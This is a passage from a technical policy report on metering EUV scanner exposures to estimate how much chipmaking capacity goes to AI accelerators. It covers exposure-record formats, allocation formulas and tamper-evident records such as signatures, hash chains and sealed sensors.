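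The 20% is a guess, and SemiWiki's analysis predates the latest scanners. Even so, a verifier given only a total could not tell whether it was a count of passes or of finished wafers, or how much of it was for products. ASML's published figures also do not break down wafers by mask or product.

A charge for each wafer exposed would create another useful record, because ASML and the chipmaker would both have a financial reason to check the count. Public evidence for such charges is weak. ASML (2026) earned €2.8 billion from machines already in customers' factories in the second quarter of 2026. It divides this business into upgrades and service and does not mention fees per wafer, though a confidential service contract could include them. The price of a new scanner depends partly on how many wafers it can process, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML looks to increase prices of its Low-NA EUV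 tools*, but that is a charge for capacity rather than use.

Many of ASML's upgrades are now mainly software, which customers can install without stopping a scanner for long. This suggests ASML could add a standard exposure report to existing scanners with a software update, if governments required one and chipmakers agreed. Because upgrades also change a scanner's speed, a verifier should use recorded exposure times instead of estimating scanner-hours from the scanner model's rated speed.

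### What the records lack

Chipmakers do not share a common format for exposure records. SEMI's standards make messages readable, but leave factories considerable freedom over what to put in them. For example, Critical Manufacturing's *Naming and Report Conventions*, part of a manual for MES software, suggests numbers 500 to 599 for reports about wafers, but reserves only the first 11 for standard reports and leaves the rest for each project's needs. Two factories with the same software could therefore report a wafer's dose under different report numbers.

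The problem is worse across a whole factory. Porsche Consulting's *From Hype to Impact*, written with members of SEMI's European smart manufacturing group, reports that older equipment often lacks standard interfaces and cites more than 2,700 systems in Intel's factories. EUV scanners should be easier, since all are fairly recent and come from one manufacturer. A verifier could specify a short record like the sample above, and each chipmaker would write software to produce it from its own data.

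The records also identify products by internal codes. "K7-114" could be a phone processor or an accelerator, and the code can change when the factory moves the product to a new version of its process. Mask identifiers solve both problems if the factory and the registry use the same ones. If the factory uses its own, someone would have to check both the factory's list and the registry's against the labels on the masks.

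Tracing wafers after they leave the factory also requires records of how lot numbers change. A factory may split a lot in two, or combine the remains of several lots after some wafers break. A packaging company may then give the dies new lot numbers. Each company can usually trace its own part of the chain, but a verifier would need to match the old lot numbers to the new ones before it could use sales or packaging records to correct the product type of wafers already counted.

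How long a factory keeps its records depends on its own needs and its customers' demands. Chipmakers have good reason to keep basic lot histories for years in case a chip fails in use, especially in a car. They have less reason to keep detailed scanner logs once the wafers have passed their tests, but metering might require those logs for much longer. Suppose a factory exposes wafers for a graphics die in January 2027 and finishes them in June, and the designer sells the last dies in mid-2028. The verifier could not settle how the January exposures divide between gaming cards and accelerators until then, eighteen months after exposure. An agreement would have to set a minimum retention period, perhaps three years after exposure, and require the factory to save the logs before its systems delete them.

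Wafers that never become products are harder to account for. Factories use them to adjust recipes, develop new processes and check that scanners work properly. The MES can mark a lot as production or engineering, but companies may define these categories differently. One might label the first 500 wafers of a new accelerator as engineering, while another might count them as production because it sells the chips that work.

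Some exposures may not appear in the MES. ASML's engineers expose wafers while installing or repairing a scanner, before they hand it over to the factory, and a chipmaker's engineers may sometimes run tests directly from the scanner's controls. Suppose a scanner's own counter shows 100,000 passes in a month, while the MES lists 91,000 for production and 6,000 for engineering. The other 3,000 may be legitimate calibration runs, but only the scanner's log could show which masks they used. A meter should therefore collect both sets of records and put development and test wafers in their own category when calculating each product's share.

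## Calculating each product type's share of EUV use

Adding up the exposure records would be easy, but the result depends heavily on what the verifier counts. For the same month of production, the calculated share of EUV used for AI accelerators can be 20% or 40%.

### Units and formula

| Unit | What it counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer | Each wafer once | Treats a wafer with 5 EUV passes like one with 20 |
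| EUV pass | Each exposure of a whole wafer through one mask | Ignores how long the exposure takes |
| Field | Each scan of the mask onto the wafer | Changes with the size of the field |
| Scanner-hour | The time that scanners spend on the work | Makes the same work look larger on a slow scanner |

Chipmakers already use a measure close to the EUV pass. TSMC reported that its share of "EUV wafer moves" was 60% in the first half of 2020, according to Wccftech's *TSMC Shares Major EUV Chipmaking Lead and Plans For 2nm Production Plant* (2021).

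Scanner-hours are the best measure of capacity, because time is what a factory runs out of. No published proposal appears to give a formula for dividing it among products. A simple one would be

*U* = Σ (*n* × *t*),

where *U* is a product type's total use, *n* is the number of wafers in a lot that the scanner exposes through one mask, and *t* is the scanner time per pass. The sum covers every lot of that type and every EUV exposure the lot goes through, so a layer that needs two masks adds two terms. Dividing *U* by the total for all product types gives the share. Setting *t* to 1 gives the share by passes instead.

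In the sample exposure record, a lot has 24 wafers at 22 seconds each, so one layer adds 528 seconds. If the factory reworks one wafer, *n* becomes 25 and the layer adds 550 seconds.

The verifier should count each pass in the month when it happens, since a wafer can keep returning to the scanners for months. Wafers that break halfway through production also count, because they have already used scanner time. The sum may need records from more than one site. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) reports that TSMC is moving some process layers from its 3-nanometre factories to others to free capacity.

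### EUV passes for one gigawatt of AI chips

Dylan Patel, who runs the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, did a similar calculation in a March 2026 podcast interview, *Dylan Patel — Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks*. He estimated how much EUV it takes to make enough Rubin chips, Nvidia's newest generation of accelerators, to fill a one-gigawatt data centre.

Patel's estimate starts with 55,000 wafers of 3-nanometre logic, 6,000 of 5-nanometre logic and 170,000 of DRAM. The 3-nanometre wafers take 20 EUV passes each, or 1.1 million passes altogether. The other wafers bring the total to roughly 2 million.

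Patel does not say how many passes the other wafers take, but his total allows an estimate. Even at 20 passes each, the 5-nanometre wafers would account for only 120,000 of the remaining 900,000 passes. The DRAM wafers must account for most of the rest, at about five passes each. The 3-nanometre wafers make up 24% of the wafers but 55% of the passes.

To convert passes into scanners, Patel assumes that a scanner exposes 75 wafers an hour and is available 90% of the time. In a year it would make

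75 × 0.9 × 8,760 ≈ 591,000 passes,

so a gigawatt would need about 3.4 scanners for a year. Patel rounds this to 3.5.

### EUV layers in current processes

The number of EUV layers varies a lot between manufacturing processes, and chipmakers rarely publish it. Patel says a 3-nanometre wafer needs about 70 masks, 20 of them for EUV. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* describes the same process as using EUV on only "a handful" of layers.

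Even the figure of 20 may not apply to every 3-nanometre chip. TSMC's second version of the process, N3E, has far fewer EUV layers than the first, N3B, according to Chiam and colleagues. Two "3-nanometre" chips can therefore use quite different amounts of EUV. Google's latest accelerators use N3E, and Rubin uses a later version called N3P.

For memory, *Estimating EUV Production Wafer Throughput in 2026* (Chen, 2026) cites Korean press reports that SK hynix uses four EUV layers in its 1b generation of DRAM and plans five for the newer 1c. These numbers fit the five passes that Patel's total implies. *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (Statementdog, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of ASML's call with investors, reports that the number of EUV layers is still growing.

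Memory makers have also adopted EUV at different times. Patel, Koch and Graphein wrote in *ASML Dilemma* (December 2023) that Micron was making the world's densest DRAM with DUV, while Samsung had fully adopted EUV. At that time, a meter would have recorded EUV use for Samsung's memory and little or none for Micron's, even if both went into the same kind of server. EUV use therefore doesn't reliably show how much memory each company makes.

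### Why scanners run below their rated speed

Patel's figure of 75 wafers an hour is about a third of ASML's rating of 220 for the NXE:3800E. At the rated speed and the same 90% availability, a gigawatt would need fewer than 1.2 scanners.

ASML's rating assumes favourable conditions, in which the scanner prints 96 full fields per wafer at a dose of 30 mJ/cm² and, as Maas and colleagues specify, the mirror that collects light from the source is clean. In a factory, this mirror gets dirty. A SemiWiki summary of a 2021 ASML talk put the loss at 10% after about 46 days of operation. Pellicles absorb more of the light, and many scanners in use are older models with lower ratings.

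Dose probably matters more. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3400C* lists speeds for that older scanner of at least 170 wafers an hour at 20 mJ/cm² and 135 at 30. These speeds equal 21.2 and 26.7 seconds per wafer, so each extra mJ/cm² adds about 0.55 seconds. If this trend continued, the scanner would slow to 75 wafers an hour at around 69 mJ/cm². A brighter light source helps, but SemiWiki calculates that even a 500-watt source cannot keep a scanner above 100 wafers an hour once the dose passes 100 mJ/cm².

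The average of about 40 wafers an hour mentioned earlier fits ASML's totals for 2022, which Maas and colleagues presented. But 51 scanners each exposed more than 500,000 wafers that year, an average of at least 57 an hour. The highest one-day total was just over 3,000 wafers, or 125 an hour, on a model rated at 160.

These averages include time when scanners were idle, under repair or still being installed. Patel's figure of 75 applies only while a scanner is available, so the comparable figure is 67.5. That is well above the 2022 average but below what the best scanners achieved.

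Chen arrives at an even lower speed from a recent purchase. In March 2026, SK hynix disclosed an order for EUV scanners worth nearly 12 trillion won, about $8 billion. Chen takes this to mean around 40 machines and assumes that half of them will support 100,000 extra wafers a month with five EUV layers each. The average scanner would then have to make

100,000 × 5 ÷ 20 = 25,000 passes a month,

or 43 an hour at 80% availability. Chen reasons that SK hynix would have bought fewer scanners if each could do much more, and concludes that the real speed is below about 50.

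This conclusion relies on several guesses. Tom's Hardware puts the order at roughly 30 scanners. Using half of that, 15, the same calculation would give 58 an hour. SK hynix may also want spare capacity, or plan to use more of the scanners for later products. Chen acknowledges that either low speed or low utilisation could explain the result.

EUV scanners have also become faster. TSMC has over ten times as many as in 2019 but processes more than 30 times as many wafers, according to Tom's Hardware's *How TSMC managed to increase efficiency of ASML's EUV tools*. Output per scanner has therefore roughly tripled.

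Outside estimates of AI's share of EUV use depend heavily on the assumed scanner speed. Patel expects about 700 EUV scanners by 2030, and compares them with Sam Altman's goal of adding a gigawatt of computing a week. At 3.5 scanners per gigawatt, 52 gigawatts a year would occupy 182 scanners, or 26% of the total. If the average scanner ran twice as fast, the same chips would need 13%. Exposure records would remove the need to assume a speed.

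### One month of production

The following example uses invented numbers. In one month, a group of factories exposes:

- 10,000 accelerator wafers, with 20 EUV passes of 48 seconds each;
- 10,000 phone processor wafers, also with 20 passes of 48 seconds;
- 30,000 DRAM wafers, with 5 passes of 30 seconds.

Forty-eight seconds per pass equals Patel's 75 wafers an hour. The DRAM layers take less time per pass in this example because they need a lower dose.

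| Product type | Wafers | EUV passes | Scanner-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 10,000 (20%) | 200,000 (36.4%) | 2,667 (40.5%) |
| Phone processors | 10,000 (20%) | 200,000 (36.4%) | 2,667 (40.5%) |
| DRAM | 30,000 (60%) | 150,000 (27.3%) | 1,250 (19.0%) |

The accelerators' share doubles between the first column and the last, while DRAM's share falls from 60% to 19%, because each accelerator wafer needs four times as many passes as a DRAM wafer and each pass takes 60% longer.

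The choice of unit makes a large difference only when a verifier combines logic with memory, or old processes with new ones. It matters much less within a single process. Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI will account for just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers in 2026 and 86% in 2027. Their figures cover accelerators and the processors and networking chips that go with them. If these wafers need about as many EUV passes as phone wafers, at similar doses, AI's share of scanner-hours on that process will also be close to 60% in 2026.

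To find AI's total share, the verifier would also have to split the DRAM wafers between HBM and ordinary DRAM. If half of the DRAM wafers in the example were for HBM, AI would account for 3,292 scanner-hours, or 50%. Counting memory by storage capacity instead of by wafers would give HBM a lower share. Chiam and colleagues estimate that HBM needs about three times as many wafers as ordinary DRAM for the same amount of storage, and that the ratio is approaching four with the newest generation. The verifier would have to apply one of the classification rules described earlier to dies with several uses before adding them to the table.

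Scanner-hours also have a weakness, because the share depends on which machines a factory uses. Suppose the 48-second passes are on NXE:3800E scanners and the factory moves all its accelerator production to the older NXE:3600D, rated at 160 wafers an hour. Each pass would take about 66 seconds, and the accelerators' share would rise from 40.5% to 48.4% with no change in the number of wafers.

A verifier could correct for this by converting all times to hours on one reference model. An hour on an NXE:3600D would count as 160/220, or 0.73, of an hour on an NXE:3800E. The conversion would be approximate because the difference in speed between two models depends on the dose.

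### Charging for test wafers, rework and development

Some scanner time doesn't belong to any product that the factory sells. Suppose that test wafers, rework and development take 8% of all the scanner-hours in the example. The total rises to 7,156 hours, of which 572 are shared. The accelerators' share then depends on who is charged for them:

| Rule for the shared hours | Accelerators' share |
|---|---|
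| Report them as a separate category | 37.3% |
| Divide them in proportion to production hours | 40.5% |
| Charge them all to accelerators | 45.3% |

Rework and test wafers for a particular design are easy to assign, because the record shows which mask and product they were for. Wafers that check whether a scanner is working properly benefit every product the scanner prints, so it makes sense to divide their exposures proportionally among those products.

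Hours spent developing a new process are harder to assign, because they come before the factory knows which products will use the process most. The first buyers of TSMC's 3-nanometre chips were mainly phone and PC companies, as Chiam and colleagues describe. A verifier dividing the development hours at that time would have assigned them largely to phones and PCs. Now that AI takes most of the wafers, the same hours would seem to belong more to AI. Recalculating old totals every time demand shifted would make the meter confusing, which is another reason to keep process development in its own category.

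The range could be much wider than in this example. Chen's *Assessing EUV Wafer Output* (2023), the SemiWiki analysis mentioned earlier, gives several possible breakdowns of scanner time. In one, research and development took as many hours as production, and in others it took more. These breakdowns are guesses, but if half of all scanner-hours were shared, the accelerators' share could be anywhere from 20% to 70%. Publishing the shared hours next to the product totals would let readers see how much the shares depend on the allocation rule.

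Idle time and repairs are different because nobody is using the scanner. If the factories in the example have 11 scanners, they have about 8,030 scanner-hours in the month, and accelerators use 33% of that capacity, compared with 37.3% of actual use. An agreement would have to specify which share it uses. The difference is larger for machines that break down often. ASML's high-NA scanners were available 84% of the time in July 2026, with a target of 90% for the fourth quarter, according to van Gerven (2026), in *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year-end*.

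### High-NA scanners

High-NA scanners will make it harder to compare EUV use over time, because they can replace several exposures with one. Malik's *The Future Of EUV* reports that Intel found a layer needing three exposures on a standard scanner could need only one with high NA. A meter that counted exposures would show a two-thirds drop in EUV use for that layer, even though the factory was making the same chips.

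Scanner time falls by less. At rated speeds, three passes on an NXE:3800E take 49 seconds per wafer, while one pass on the EXE:5200B, ASML's current high-NA model, takes about 21 seconds (175 wafers an hour). The two ratings are not quite comparable, because ASML quotes the EXE:5200B's speed at a dose of 50 mJ/cm² and the NXE:3800E's at 30 mJ/cm².

High-NA scanners also cost far more. Tom's Hardware gives prices of about $380 million for the high-NA EXE:5200B and $180 million for the standard NXE:3800E. Weighting scanner time by price makes 21 seconds on the high-NA machine equivalent to 43 on the standard one. By that measure, replacing three standard passes with one high-NA pass saves only about an eighth of the EUV capacity, and replacing two would increase the capacity used. In 2023, Patel and colleagues also concluded that two standard passes would be cheaper than one high-NA pass for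 several generations of chips. They argued that each of the two passes prints less dense features and can therefore use a much lower dose.

The smaller field of High-NA scanners is a particular problem for accelerators. It measures 26 by 16.5 millimetres, or 429 square millimetres. A typical phone processor fits easily, but Nvidia's H100 is 814 square millimetres, and a factory would have to stitch a die that size together from more than one exposure.

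Stitching slows the EXE:5200B from 175 wafers an hour to 135 (about 27 seconds per wafer), so a stitched layer would take about 30% more scanner time than an unstitched one. TrendForce's *ASML Advances High-NA EUV Toward HVM as 10 Systems Reportedly Go Live* (2026) says the scanner has reached 135 wafers an hour in acceptance tests.

A stitched layer uses two masks, so the records could also show two passes, one for each mask, when the scanner has covered the wafer only once. Counting the fields would reveal this, because covering a wafer takes about 192 half-size fields in total, whether they come from one mask or two.

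Chipmakers will switch to high NA at different times. Samsung and SK hynix plan to use it for mass-produced DRAM in 2028, according to TechSpot's *ASML targets 2033 for High-NA EUV with larger masks* (2026). TSMC intends to start in 2030, and Tom's Hardware reports that the company will not use high NA for its A16 and A14 processes.

If memory makers switch to high-NA first, accelerators could appear to take a growing share of EUV even though their production hasn't changed. If one high-NA pass replaced three of the five DRAM passes in the example, DRAM would fall to 90,000 passes, and the accelerators' share of all passes would rise from 36.4% to 40.8%.

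### Larger masks and faster scanners

ASML and its largest customers hope to eliminate stitching by making the masks bigger. The new format is usually called 12-inch, though the masks would measure 6 by 12 inches (Shilov, 2026, *TSMC, Samsung, and Intel shore up support with ASML*). A mask twice as long could hold the pattern for a full-size field. ASML and TSMC aim to have a pilot line by 2031 and be ready for production by 2033 (ASML, 2026). Samsung has joined the initiative, and Intel has promoted the larger format for more than three years.

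Marco Pieters, ASML's chief technology officer, told Reuters that larger masks would raise the productivity of high-NA scanners by 40%. A mask registry would then have one entry for a layer that previously needed two, and the number of fields per wafer would fall by half. The verifier would have to record the mask format with each exposure to avoid mistaking these drops for a fall in chip output.

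Standard scanners are getting faster too. ASML expects a 1,000-watt light source to allow 330 wafers an hour by 2030, according to heise online's *EUV Lithography*. A limit of 100,000 scanner-hours would permit 22 million passes at the NXE:3800E's rated speed, but 33 million on the faster machines. To keep the limit from loosening as scanners speed up, an agreement could define it in hours on a reference scanner. When ASML released a new model, the verifier could run the same test wafers at several doses on the new and reference scanners, then use the difference in time to update the conversion to reference hours.

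## How far the records could resist tampering

These calculations all assume that the exposure records are true. Factories have good reason to keep them accurate today, but a limit on AI chips would give some companies and governments a reason to falsify them. No record system can rule that out, so a more realistic aim is to make the records tamper-evident, meaning that any change leaves a trace the verifier can find.

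### Who could change which record

| Who | What they control | What they could misstate |
|---|---|---|
| Customer (the chip's designer) | Layout file, product declaration, its own sales records | What the chip is for |
| Employee | The systems their job gives them access to | Individual lots or masks |
| Factory owner | MES, network, mask store, access to the scanners, often the mask shop | Almost any record on the site |
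| Government | The companies on its territory and the inspectors' access to them | Almost any record in the country |

A customer can lie about the product but not about the number of wafers, because it never touches the scanner. An employee might change a few entries to hide a mistake or to run extra wafers for a counterfeiter, but other systems would probably still hold the true figures, and the owner would want to catch them.

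Tampering by the factory's owner is harder to guard against. The owner wants accurate logs because the factory uses them to schedule its machines and to improve yield, the share of chips that work. But a quota would give the owner a reason to show outsiders false ones. Suppose an agreement allows a factory 500,000 EUV passes a quarter for accelerators, and its customers order enough to require 600,000. The owner would gain by making 600,000 passes and reporting 500,000, but would still need the true figures to run the factory. It would have to keep two sets of records, and the engineers, planners and accountants who work with the true set might notice.

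The owner could omit the 100,000 passes or report them under another product. To omit them, the owner would have to control the scanner's own records. An exposure counter would not detect that passes had been falsely reported as phone processors, but the owner would need a false product declaration or a false mask identifier to report them that way. At a foundry, an honest customer could contradict either one.

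A government could order a company to falsify its records and stay silent about it, or delay inspectors' entry to the site. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* sorts adversaries into commercial actors, well-funded non-state groups, and states. It argues that protection against the first two only has to make cheating more expensive than complying, while protection against a state should leave evidence that inspectors can find later, which is how the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) approaches nuclear material.

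The paper considers laboratory attacks on AI chips impractical on a large scale, even for states, because an attacker would have to alter thousands of chips one at a time. There are far fewer EUV scanners. ASML counted 314 in use worldwide in 2026, according to TechSpot's *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China* (2026). A government with a few dozen on its territory could feasibly tamper with every one. The small number also makes inspection easier, since fewer than two visits a day would cover all 314 scanners twice a year.

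Several parties might also cheat together. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), ranks such combinations from 0 to 10. For example, a hardware Trojan, which is a malicious circuit hidden in a chip, scores 10 if the designer, the integrator (who combines circuits from different sources) and the manufacturer all collude. The score falls to 8 without the manufacturer and to 6 without the designer, because the designer knows best where a Trojan would escape notice. The scores show which combinations are worse, but not by how much.

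Rekhi and colleagues do not cover production records, where the ranking would probably be different. A foundry that wanted to hide exposure passes would matter more than its customer because the foundry has the scanners, but it would still need the customer to keep quiet about how many chips it received. A memory maker that packages its own chips could hide passes without anyone else's help.

### Signing records inside the scanner

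The chip industry has its own reasons to want records that nobody can alter unnoticed. In a conference talk summarised in SEMI's *Silicon Provenance* (2026), Prabhu Jayanna of AMD proposed that every major manufacturing step leave a permanent record. Digital signatures and hashes would connect the design files to the finished chip, and outside auditors would check the results. Jayanna wants to expose counterfeit and sabotaged chips, but a meter could use the same tools.

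A digital signature relies on a pair of matching keys. A security chip inside the scanner would hold the secret key and use it to compute a signature for each exposure record. The verifier would hold the public key, which can check a signature but cannot create one. If anyone later changed a record from 24 wafers to 14, the signature would no longer match.

The scanner should sign each record before sending it to the MES, because the owner controls the MES and could change unsigned records. ASML could install the secret signing key when it builds the scanner. Nvidia's H100 accelerator has a similar design, with keys fused into the chip and a check at start-up that its firmware (built-in software) carries a valid signature. The firmware check matters as much as the key, because a scanner with altered software could put genuine signatures on false records.

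*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that even on the H100, these protections do not protect the chip from physical attack. Nvidia designed them to keep customers' data separate in cloud computing. The paper also rates the H100's existing performance counters as the weakest basis for metering, because they are meant for debugging and software can access them. A scanner's maintenance counters may have the same weakness.

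A valid signature shows which scanner produced a record and that nobody has changed the record since, but not that the scanner identified the mask correctly. To check the identification, inspectors would have to compare the mask itself with its registry entry.

### A hash chain with three entries

Signatures protect individual records, but an owner could still delete a whole record along with its signature. A hash chain, like the one Bloom and colleagues propose for layout edits, would make the deletion visible.

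For example, a toy hash function could multiply the previous hash by 7, add the number of wafers and keep the last two digits. The chain starts from 0.

| Entry | Mask | Wafers | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 24 | 0 × 7 + 24 = 24 | 24 |
| 2 | B | 25 | 24 × 7 + 25 = 193 | 93 |
| 3 | A | 20 | 93 × 7 + 20 = 671 | 71 |

The scanner sends the last hash, 71, to the verifier. If the owner then deletes entry 2, entry 3 comes directly after entry 1, and its hash becomes 88, the last two digits of 24 × 7 + 20 = 188. When an inspector recalculates the chain from the factory's log, the result does not match the verifier's 71.

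Now suppose that the second entry is false from the start, because it lists 5 wafers when the scanner exposed 25. Its hash is the last two digits of 24 × 7 + 5 = 173, which are 73. The third entry's hash is the last two digits of 73 × 7 + 20 = 531, which are 31, and the scanner sends 31 to the verifier. An inspector who later recalculates the chain from the recorded entries also gets 31, so the check can't detect an entry that was false when the scanner wrote it.

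With only a hundred possible hashes, a cheat could easily find another set of entries that ends in 71. A real hash function such as SHA-256 makes this practically impossible, and it would cover the whole record, including the mask, the dose and the time.

The verifier must receive the hashes regularly, because an owner who could rewrite the log before sending any hash could delete an entry and recalculate every hash after it. Entries at the end of the log are also vulnerable until the next hash is sent, since no later hash depends on them yet.

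### Fixing the time and keeping copies

A hash chain shows the order of the entries but not when the scanner wrote them. The scanner has a clock, but someone at the factory or ASML can presumably reset it. The verifier could establish when entries were written without relying on that clock by sending the scanner a new random number every hour. The security chip would add the number to the chain, and at the end of the hour it would send back the latest hash.

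Nobody could have predicted the random number, so the entries that follow it must have been written after it was issued. The entries before the returned hash must already have existed when the verifier received it. Each entry therefore belongs to a known hour, in which an NXE:3800E running at its rated speed could make at most 220 passes. If the connection failed for a day, an entry could be placed only within a 24-hour period, in which the machine could make up to 5,280 passes.

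The verifier's copy of the hashes protects against changes by the factory, but a chipmaker accused of cheating might claim that the verifier had altered its copy. ASML, which already receives some diagnostic data, could hold another copy. One 32-byte SHA-256 hash per hour from each of 314 scanners would total only about 88 megabytes a year. The full records could stay at the factory until an inspector asked for them.

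Extra copies of the records are useful only if their holders are unlikely to collude. The copies also all come from the same scanner, so if its record is false, they will still match.

### Sealed sensors

The verifier needs information from a source other than the scanner to expose an entry that was false when the scanner wrote it. One source could be the verifier's own sensor, with its own power, clock and secret key, and no connection to the factory's software. It could count wafers entering the scanner or read the identifiers on masks. If the sensor counted 25 wafers in an hour and the log listed 5, inspectors would know to investigate that hour.

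Because the factory's owner would control the room around the sensor, the verifier would put the sensor in a sealed case that shows visible damage if anyone opens it. Inspectors would check the seal at each visit. The IAEA uses seals and cameras in a similar way at nuclear sites. The sensor would also have to record any loss of power and detect if someone moved it.

The owner, in turn, would worry that the sensor might be collecting trade secrets. Arms control researchers have a simple remedy for such mutual suspicion. The verifier could bring several identical sensors, and the owner could choose some at random to take apart and others to install. A verifier that had hidden something in the sensors would risk discovery every time.

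An EUV scanner prints in a vacuum and tolerates very little contamination or vibration, so chipmakers would not let a verifier attach equipment wherever it liked. ASML would probably have to approve the position of each sensor or build a place for it into the scanner.

### Security in today's factories

Chip factories already have security standards, but these mostly guard against outsiders. SEMI published two in early 2022. TSMC and a Taiwanese research institute led E187, which sets minimum requirements for factory machines, covering operating systems, network security, protection of the machine's computers, and monitoring. Intel and the software company Cimetrix led E188, which is meant to keep suppliers from bringing malware into the factory when they install or repair machines (Amano, *SEMI Publishes First Cybersecurity Standards*).

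SEMI's standards are voluntary, but large customers and governments can make them hard to avoid. In September 2023, TSMC began requiring a checklist for E187, SEMI's cybersecurity standard for chipmaking equipment, for machines that can connect to the internet, according to SEMI. Taiwan's government and SEMI set up a certification scheme for the standard on 23 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Semiconductor equipment cybersecurity standard certification scheme SEMI E187*. Taiwan's Institute for Information Industry became the first laboratory certified to test machines against E187, according to TaiwanPlus' *Taiwan Sets New Cybersecurity Standards for Chip Suppliers*.

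A newer standard, E191, which SEMI published in October 2024, could be more directly useful to a verifier. Under it, suppliers' computers report the name, version and build number of their operating systems to the factory. A meter would need a similar report for the scanner's own software, preferably with a hash that the verifier could compare with an approved version.

These standards are all designed to protect a factory's owner from attackers, so they aren't meant to stop the owner from changing its own records. They would still help a meter, because a verifier would find it hard to prove that the owner had falsified an entry if hackers could easily have changed it.

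Old software makes factories difficult to secure. A large chipmaker has perhaps 1,500 machines from 75 suppliers, with some 30 types of operating system, according to TSMC in *Industry Pushes For Fab Tool Security Standards* (LaPedus, 2020). An operating system lasts four to six years on average, and an executive at the test equipment maker Teradyne says factory machines last three to four times as long. Many essential machines still run Windows XP or Windows 2000, according to Electronic Design's *How to Secure a Semiconductor Fab* (2026), written by an executive at a company that sells factory security. SEMI's *Breaking Point* (2026) reports that speakers at a 2025 industry conference also mentioned poorly protected connections for remote maintenance.

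EUV scanners are newer, but chipmakers began high-volume EUV production around 2019, so the original operating systems on the oldest production scanners are probably no longer supported. EUV scanners also share a network with the MES and older machines. This is another reason to sign exposure records inside the scanner, before they enter that network.

On the evening of 3 August 2018, a virus infected computers and factory machines at several TSMC sites in Taiwan. Staff had made a mistake while installing software for a new machine, and the virus spread when they connected it to the network. Two days later, TSMC had restored about 80% of the affected machines and expected to finish the next day (TSMC, 2018). In its annual report, TSMC put the loss at NT$2.6 billion ($85 million) and acknowledged that its firewalls had failed to stop the spread. After the incident, it introduced an automated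 system to block the installation of unprotected machines.

TSMC said that the virus did not compromise the integrity of its data. But a meter running at the time might have lost contact with many scanners at once. A verifier would need a rule for such gaps, because otherwise a dishonest factory could blame missing records on a computer fault.

Brazil has a strict rule of this kind for biodiesel. Article 12 of a 2005 law requires a producer to stop production immediately if the flow meter that controls it fails (quoted in a digest of Supreme Federal Court decisions, STF 2025). Chipmakers would fight a similar rule, since even a few hours of lost production can cost them millions of dollars. A milder rule would let the scanner keep running but count the time missing from the records as accelerator production at full speed. A ten-hour gap on an NXE:3800E would then add 2,200 passes to the factory's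 AI total, unless the factory could prove what it had printed.

### Remote shut-off and ASML's access

Besides reading data from its customers' scanners, ASML may be able to disable them remotely. In May 2024, Bloomberg reported that ASML and TSMC had ways to disable the machines if China invaded Taiwan. Bloomberg Law's *ASML, TSMC Can Disable Chip Machines If China Invades Taiwan* (2024) cites unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said ASML had reassured the Dutch government that it could do this remotely. TechCentral, which carried the same report, connects the shut-off with the regular servicing and updates that EUV scanners need. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment. Nobody has published how the shut-off works or whether anyone has tested it on a customer's scanner.

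In 2026, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick asked ASML whether one of its EUV scanners had reached China. ASML responded with a document for officials in Washington, which Bloomberg reviewed. The document lists 314 scanners in use and 26 that customers have retired, and places none in China. ASML wrote that it automatically detects "any interruption, abnormal behavior, or loss of connectivity", and that customers cannot move a scanner without its help. EUV scanners communicate with ASML continuously, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped* (2026).

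If both reports are right, data travels from the scanner to ASML and at least some commands can travel back, so the connection a meter needs may already exist. But ASML's statements do not establish that it sees which masks a customer uses or how many wafers the customer exposes. Aki Fujimura, chief executive of the chip software company D2S, also told LaPedus that many factories physically separate their machines' network from any computer with outside access. These factories may make an exception for ASML through a controlled gateway, which they could presumably close. ASML would notice the lost connection but would not know what the scanner printed while disconnected.

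ASML could also falsify records, because a company that can shut off a scanner through its software can probably change the software that writes the exposure log. ASML has little commercial reason to do so, but the Dutch government could pressure it, just as other governments could pressure their chipmakers. The verifier could reduce this risk by having an independent laboratory examine each software update before ASML installs it.

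The dispute over whether ASML shipped EUV-related equipment to China suggests that governments would not accept the company's word alone. Senior US officials told Bloomberg they had evidence of such shipments but declined to share it. ASML denied shipping any scanner or any part specially designed for one. In *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*, the Dutch foreign trade minister, Sjoerdsma (2026), told parliament in July that the authorities had no cause for enforcement at that time and refused to discuss individual companies in public. If officials of an allied government doubt ASML's account of where a bus-sized machine is, a rival government is unlikely to trust its count of exposures. Signed records would be more persuasive because each government could check the signatures and recalculate the hashes itself.

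Combining the meter with the shut-off, so that a scanner stopped when its owner reached a quota, would make the meter much harder for governments to accept. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* predicts that many states will reject remote control of AI chips because it would give a few countries power over everyone else's. Governments could accept a meter more easily if its connection carried only records and hashes out of the scanner and the verifier's random numbers in.

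### Brazil's counters on drinks lines

Brazil tried something close to a product meter in its drinks industry, where some producers were evading tax by understating their output. It first required flow meters, which measure how much liquid passes through a production line. A 2008 law then created the Sistema de Controle de Produção de Bebidas (Sicobe), which counted individual bottles and cans and identified the type of drink, the packaging and the brand. The change from flow meters to Sicobe resembles the step from counting all EUV passes together to counting them separately for each mask.

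Factory owners did not control the counters. Federal Revenue of Brazil's *Federal Revenue improves control of beverage production in the country* (2008) says that the state mint, the Casa da Moeda, installed them under the tax authority's supervision. The counters sent their counts to the tax authority in real time. Diário do Nordeste's *Revenue retires flow meter* (2010) reported that owners no longer had to keep the flow meters once a factory had Sicobe or was installing it. This saved the owners money but removed a second measurement that inspectors could have compared with the counts.

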